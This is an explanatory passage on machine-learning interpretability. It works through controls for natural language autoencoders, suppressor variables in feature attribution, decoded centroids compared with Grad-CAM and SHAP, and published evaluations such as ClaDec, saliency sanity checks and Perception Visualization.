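A language model can fill gaps much as an image generator does. Mayo and colleagues also tested a method that uses a language model to reconstruct the words people hear from brain recordings. When they compressed the signal to a single number, the output was still fluent, but it described someone running to a bathroom and being sick, while the real speaker was talking about having moved to Florida. With random numbers instead of brain data, the method scored about 0.79 on a common measure of similarity in meaning. A reader who didn't know this baseline could mistake a score of 0.79 for success.

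The natural language autoencoders that Šekrst and Geld analyse carry the same risk when they describe a language model's internal state. Suppose the model under study is given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the description of its state mentions Paris. The autoencoder may have decoded Paris from the state, or it may have decoded only the tower and added the city from its own knowledge.

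To apply the null-signal control here, the researcher gives the describer a state from another text and checks how often its description still seems to fit the original one. If the original text is about towers, a state from another text about towers is a stricter control than one from a recipe, because the general topic stays the same. The researcher can also give another language model the original text without any internal state and ask it to guess what the first model is representing. If its guesses are as accurate as the descriptions, the descriptions' accuracy doesn't show that they reveal anything beyond the text.

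Giving the two models conflicting knowledge provides a sharper test. Researchers could train the first model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, confirm that it answers "Rome", and leave the describer unchanged. If the text doesn't mention Rome but the description does, the description must draw on the first model's state. If the description still mentions Paris, the describer probably relied on its own knowledge, although the state may retain some trace of the old answer. Training a simple classifier to predict the city from the states would help distinguish these explanations.

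## Decoded centroids and feature attribution compared

A feature attribution only scores the parts of an existing input, so it can't introduce a crossbar that the input lacks. If a network misreads a scan of a 3 as an 8, an attribution can be used to ask which pixels of that scan raised the score for 8, and the result would be different for another scan. The decoded centroid of the threes is the same picture whichever scan the network misread, because it describes the class rather than a particular output.

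Decoded centroids and feature attributions can therefore disagree without either being wrong. A model with two input pixels is enough to show this, but the example requires knowing how attribution methods compute their scores.

### From a gradient to a heat map

Let y be the network's score for one class. The gradient for pixel j is ∂y/∂x_j, the rate at which y changes with the pixel's brightness x_j when all other pixels are held fixed. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.05, its gradient is about 5. Computing the gradients starts with running the image through the network to get y. Backpropagation then works from the score back to the pixels, multiplying the rates of change of successive layers and adding up the products over all paths from a pixel to the score. One backward pass gives the gradients for all 784 pixels of a digit image. They describe only the effects of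 very small changes in brightness, and Schneider and Vlachos point out that they may be uninformative about larger ones.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, scores regions instead of pixels. It starts from a convolutional layer, whose output consists of several grids of numbers called channels. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, and each cell covers a region of the image. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell and averages these gradients over each channel, which gives the channel a single weight w_k. It then adds up the channels A_k, multiplied by their weights:

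map = Σ_k w_k A_k

Finally, it sets negative values to zero and enlarges the map to the size of the image.

Suppose a layer has two channels on a 2×2 grid. One has a 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, and its average gradient is 0.5. The other has a 3 and a 1 in the bottom row and zeros in the top row, and its average gradient is −1. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left, 0 in the top right, and −3 and −1 in the bottom row. After Grad-CAM removes the negative values, only the top left quarter of the image is highlighted. The map can't show which pixels within that quarter mattered, or whether colour or shape did.

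### Two pixels, two answers

Suppose an image has two pixels. Pixel 1 shows an object that is bright in one class (s = 1) and dark in the other (s = −1). Pixel 2 shows a bare wall. The lighting n varies from image to image and affects both pixels equally, and each pixel has a little noise of its own:

x₁ = s + n + e₁

x₂ = n + e₂

The lighting and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for the lighting and 0.1 for each noise term. The classes are equally common. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a general model of this kind.

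The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ by Δμ = (2, 0). If the code preserves both pixels and the decoder is accurate, one decoded centroid shows a bright object and the other a dark object, with the same wall in both. Anyone comparing them would conclude that only pixel 1 matters.

The best classifier takes into account how the pixels vary together within a class. The covariance matrix Σ has 1.1 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and the best linear weights are

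Σ⁻¹Δμ ≈ (10.48, −9.52)

The classifier therefore roughly subtracts the wall from the object, which cancels the lighting. It is right 98.9% of the time, whereas the best classifier that uses only pixel 1 is right 83.0% of the time. A classifier that assigned each image to the nearer class average would also ignore pixel 2 and reach only 83.0%. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so it marks both pixels almost equally strongly.

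An image from the dark class in strong light, with n = 1.5 and no other noise, has pixel values 0.5 and 1.5. Pixel 1 alone would suggest the bright class, but the classifier's score is 5.2 − 14.3 = −9.1, which correctly gives "dark". SHAP in its common form assigns 5.2 to pixel 1, the object, and −14.3 to pixel 2, the wall. In this attribution, the object is evidence for "bright" and the wall is the reason for the answer "dark", although the wall by itself reveals nothing about the class.

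The example also shows a weakness in the elimination test that shrinks an image's whole residual. This image differs from its centroid by 1.5 at both pixels. The answer stays "dark" if both differences shrink together, but if pixel 2 alone returns to its average of 0, the score becomes 5.2 and the answer changes. The test therefore has to vary features separately as well as together.

### Patterns and filters

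Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2014. A classifier's weights act as a filter that extracts a signal from the input, and a good filter has to cancel whatever disturbs the signal. To find out what the signal itself looks like, they proposed converting the weights into a pattern, which for each input feature is its covariance with the classifier's output:

a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x))

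For the two pixels, this gives (12.48, 0). The wall has a large weight in the filter but is absent from the pattern.

A decoded centroid is closely related to this pattern. If the classifier's score z serves as a code of one number, the best linear decoder draws pixel j as

z · Cov(x_j, z) / Var(z)

which is the pattern multiplied by a constant. The average scores of the two classes are 10.48 and −10.48, and this decoder turns them back into (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The wall is therefore missing from the decoded centroids even though they come from a score that depends heavily on it. A better decoder wouldn't help, because within each class the score is uncorrelated with the wall.

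### Whether marking the wall is a mistake

A suppressor is a variable, like the wall, that improves a prediction without carrying any information about the target on its own. Wilming and colleagues analyzed several methods and found that gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all give suppressors some importance. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. In the example above, the smallest change that brings the image to the decision boundary raises the object by 0.47 and lowers the wall by 0.43.

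The weight on a suppressor can be larger than the weight on the informative feature. If the wall reflected only 40% of the lighting and had no noise of its own, the classifier would have to multiply the wall's value by 2.5 to cancel the lighting. Choosing only the highest-scoring features therefore doesn't solve the problem. The few methods that give the suppressor a score of zero, including the pattern, all use statistics of the training data in addition to the model.

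*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) treats marking suppressors as important as a serious failure. It proposes that a feature should receive a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target, and calls this the statistical association property. The argument is based on how people use explanations. For instance, a disease's prevalence may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees age marked as important may reject a sound model, and a scientist may start looking for a link between age and the disease. Similarly, a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute might be exploiting it or removing its influence from other features, and the score alone doesn't show which.

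However, the model does use the wall. Holding the wall's value at its average lowers accuracy from 98.9% to 83.0%. Shuffling the wall's values among the images lowers it to 76.0%, because the classifier then subtracts the wrong lighting. An explanation that left out the wall would be unfaithful to what the model computes. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim only to find the features a model uses, but they question whether "using a feature" has a clear meaning when the model uses one only to remove its influence.

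Much of the dispute is about what changing pixel 2 means. Editing the pixel in the image file changes the score by 9.52 per unit. Turning up the light in the room changes both pixels, and the score moves by only 0.95. The gradient correctly describes the edit, but a viewer may take it as a description of what would happen in the room. The map is right to mark the wall if it is read as showing what the model computes, but it is a mistake to read it as a description of the class. The decoded centroid provides that description.

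How often this matters in practice is uncertain. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming and colleagues found in simulations that many popular methods failed to reject suppressors, but they note that the effect of suppressors in real applications is hard to estimate. They studied a linear model and don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target.

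### A background without any weight

The opposite disagreement also occurs. Suppose the background has a third pixel that equals x₁ − x₂ plus independent noise. Its average is 1 in the bright class and −1 in the dark class, but the best weight for it is zero because it adds only noise once a classifier has the first two pixels.

| Pixel | Difference between class averages | Weight | Accuracy with the pixel held at its average |
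|---|---|---|---|
| 1, object | 2 | 10.48 | 50.0% |
| 2, wall | 0 | −9.52 | 83.0% |
| 3, background | 2 | 0 | 98.9% |

The decoded centroids show the background as clearly as the object, even when the decoder receives only the classifier's score. This happens because the score predicts the background and the decoder learned that relation from its training images. The gradient correctly gives the background zero, but the decoded centroids and the pattern would both wrongly suggest that the model relies on it. The background also satisfies the statistical association property, which Haufe and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient.

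### Covering parts of the image

Schneider and Vlachos tested their decoder method, ClaDec, directly against Grad-CAM. They covered part of each image with a grey square of 12×12 pixels, in one of 16 positions. Each method had to pick the most and least relevant position. For Grad-CAM, they added up the values of the map inside the square. ClaDec doesn't score pixels, so they decoded the classifier's code twice, for the intact and the covered image, and added up the squared differences between the two pictures inside the square:

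relevance = Σ ‖x̂_covered − x̂‖²

They then measured the classifier's accuracy with the most relevant square covered and with the least relevant one covered. A method that finds what the classifier relies on should produce a large gap between the two, while choosing squares at random would produce none. The table gives the gap in percentage points. (The paper's tables label the colour photographs CIFAR-10, while its text says CIFAR-100.)

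| Classifier and layer | Fashion-MNIST, ClaDec | Fashion-MNIST, Grad-CAM | CIFAR, ClaDec | CIFAR, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, last | 12.4 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| VGG, third from last | 13.5 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| VGG, fifth from last | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| ResNet, last | 10.0 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 15.2 |
| ResNet, third from last | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 10.5 |
| ResNet, fifth from last | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.3 | 1.5 |

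They also ran the test on handwritten digits. Across all three data sets, ClaDec had the larger gap in eight of nine comparisons for VGG but only four of nine for ResNet.

Grad-CAM's zeros for VGG come from the layer's low resolution. VGG shrinks its grids so quickly that only one cell is left by the last layer. Enlarging that cell to the size of the image gives every pixel the same score, so the choice of square is random. Even a 2×2 grid turns into blocks 16 pixels wide, which are larger than the squares. ResNet keeps a finer grid for longer, and Grad-CAM does much better there on the photographs. The 12.4 to 0.0 result therefore shows that ClaDec can work at a layer where Grad-CAM has no spatial information left, but not that Grad-CAM is inaccurate when it has that information.

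ClaDec has the opposite difficulty at earlier layers. The codes from these layers retain so much detail that the decoder reproduces the grey square almost exactly and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, so a square's relevance depends mostly on how much its pixels differ from grey. Schneider and Vlachos show a picture of a mouse on a white background for which the "most relevant" square covers the background and the "least relevant" one covers the animal. It is therefore unclear how much of ClaDec's success comes from the classifier. Calculating the same differences from the reference autoencoder's pictures, or from the raw pixels, would show whether the gap is just as large, but the published comparison includes only Grad-CAM.

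Covering a region can also create misleading features. On handwritten digits, a grey square in an empty corner may look like part of an 8 or a 9, and ResNet's accuracy fell to between 77% and 88% even when ClaDec chose the least relevant square. The test covers part of a single image, but a decoded centroid doesn't come from a single image, so ClaDec's results can't be carried over to class averages.

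### Where attribution fails

An attribution map can look convincing even if it barely depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels, stayed much the same when the higher layers were random. Such a map can't reveal what those layers have learned, however well it outlines the object. The corresponding test for decoded centroids is to decode the codes of an untrained classifier.

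Later critics argued that the test is less decisive than it seems. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the result depends on the task. For example, some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. If the image is a digit on a black background, these methods give the black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are. The map then looks like the digit even for a random network, partly because of the image itself. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative maps can easily do well on the test. A method that drew fresh random noise for every model would pass, because its maps would change completely when the weights changed. Passing is therefore a minimum requirement, and the degree of change is a poor basis for ranking methods.

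Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their results apply to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. For sufficiently flexible models, these methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output responds to changes in a feature.

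A model with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the input x = 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Both f and g give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method has to assign the feature a score of 1 in both. But at x = 1, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −2, so the score doesn't show whether raising x slightly increases or decreases the output. A user who needs to know this can run the model at x = 1.01. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, because repeated runs of the model may then answer it better than an attribution does. The theorems don't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete, and the problem doesn't arise if the model is known to be linear.

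Evaluation hasn't settled which methods to trust. *SCAN* (Lee, Jeong and Jhang, 2026) compared ten attribution methods on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. One of its measures removes pixels from the least to the most important, then in the opposite order, and subtracts the second result from the first. Explainability, a method for transformer networks, came second on this measure with 37.1 points (54.2 − 17.0, rounded). It came last on another measure, the drop in the model's confidence when it sees only the highlighted regions. Its drop was 85.9%, compared with 38.3% for LIME. The two measures test different things, much as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do for a film review.

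Haufe and colleagues warn that developers can choose the measure that favours their own method. They also criticise the usual faithfulness measures for giving high scores to methods that mark suppressors, since removing a suppressor lowers accuracy. They cite a controlled study in which methods tended to mark visually striking features even if those features were absent from the model's training data. They propose stating formally what an explanation should reveal, then testing methods on synthetic data for which the right answer is known. They think concept-based and example-based explanations have similar weaknesses, so their proposal applies to decoded centroids too.

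### Methods that combine the two

The simplest combination multiplies each feature's weight by its pattern, as in PatternAttribution, which Wilming and colleagues discuss. Using the difference between the class averages instead of the pattern gives w_jΔμ_j. For the three pixels, these products are about 20.95, 0 and 0, and they sum to the difference between the two classes' average scores. The result correctly attributes this difference to the object, but it gives the wall a value of 0, even though the classifier loses 16 percentage points of accuracy without it. Showing the class difference and the weights side by side would preserve both facts.

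Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM*, build a saliency map from a class average. They compare the code z of one image with the mean code μ of a reference group, and compute channel weights for a map like Grad-CAM's:

w = S⁻¹(z − μ)

Here S measures how the codes of the reference group vary. If z were the centroid of another class and both classes varied in the same way, the formula would match that of the best linear classifier up to a constant factor. Because S⁻¹ corrects for joint variation, the method can mark suppressors even though it starts from a difference between averages.

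If the reference group is the image's own class, z − μ is the residual, which the decoded centroid leaves out. For handwritten zeros that a network misread, mostly as sixes, the maps marked breaks in the loop and stray curves. Such maps could usefully accompany a decoded zero. But the method doesn't use the model's prediction, so it may mark differences that don't affect the decision. In tests on chest X-rays, its maps matched the boxes marking possible pneumonia somewhat better than Grad-CAM's (0.492 compared with 0.467 on a scale up to 1). Such a comparison mainly tests plausibility, since a faithful map would score badly if the model relied on something outside the lungs.

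SCAN, a method by Lee and colleagues, combines a gradient with a decoder. It keeps only the parts of a layer's code where the gradient is highest and decodes them. The decoder also outputs a confidence map, which becomes the explanation. During training, errors at pixels with high confidence count α times as much as errors elsewhere, and another term holds the map's average close to 1/(1 + α). With α = 3, the map can assign full confidence to roughly a quarter of the image, and the loss is lowest when that quarter is the part the decoder reconstructs most accurately. The map therefore depends partly on what is easy to reconstruct, so decoder bias can affect which regions the explanation highlights as well as how it looks.

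Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2022), in *Perception Visualization*, use Grad-CAM as a mask for a decoded image. At each pixel, with Grad-CAM value m between 0 and 1 and decoded value y, they show

(1 − m) + m·y

which is white where Grad-CAM finds nothing and the decoded picture where it finds a lot. The mask shows where the model is looking, and the picture is meant to show what it perceives there. In one example, a ResNet-50 classifier mistook a neon sign for a television, and the decoded picture shows a rectangular object like a screen. Grad-CAM alone would only have marked the sign.

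The study tested this with 98 people, most of them probably machine learning students. Each person saw 30 photographs with either Grad-CAM maps or Perception Visualizations, and had to choose the model's answer from four classes or say they couldn't tell. The model was wrong on 14 of the photographs, but the participants didn't know which.

| Explanation | Participants | Correct guesses, model wrong | Correct guesses, model right |
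|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58 | 8.3% | 95.9% |
| Perception Visualization | 40 | 35.0% | 75.5% |

Over all 30 photographs, this comes to about 55% for Grad-CAM and 57% for Perception Visualization. The Grad-CAM group seems to have mostly named the object in the photograph, which gives the right answer whenever the model is correct. The decoded pictures helped people notice and identify errors but made correct answers harder to recognise. Giulivi and colleagues recommend the decoded pictures for debugging and suggest showing both kinds of explanation for other purposes.

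General distrust of blurry pictures can't easily explain the improvement. Suppose each photograph visibly contains one of the four classes, and people reject that class at random 24.5% of the time and guess among the other three. They would be right 75.5% of the time when the model was right, but only about 8% of the time when it was wrong. The observed 35.0% is far higher, so people learned something about the model's errors from the pictures. But more people probably abandoned the Perception Visualization survey, perhaps because of poor picture quality, and those who stayed may have been more attentive. The study also didn't test decoded pictures without the mask, so it can't show whether combining the two methods helped.

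To check for decoder bias, Giulivi and colleagues trained a second decoder on 8,000 ImageNet photographs instead of the classifier's own training images. The features behind the model's mistakes, such as a dog or a television, were still visible in the four examples they print. This suggests that the features came from the classifier's latent code, although both decoders learned from ordinary photographs and may share many of the same biases.
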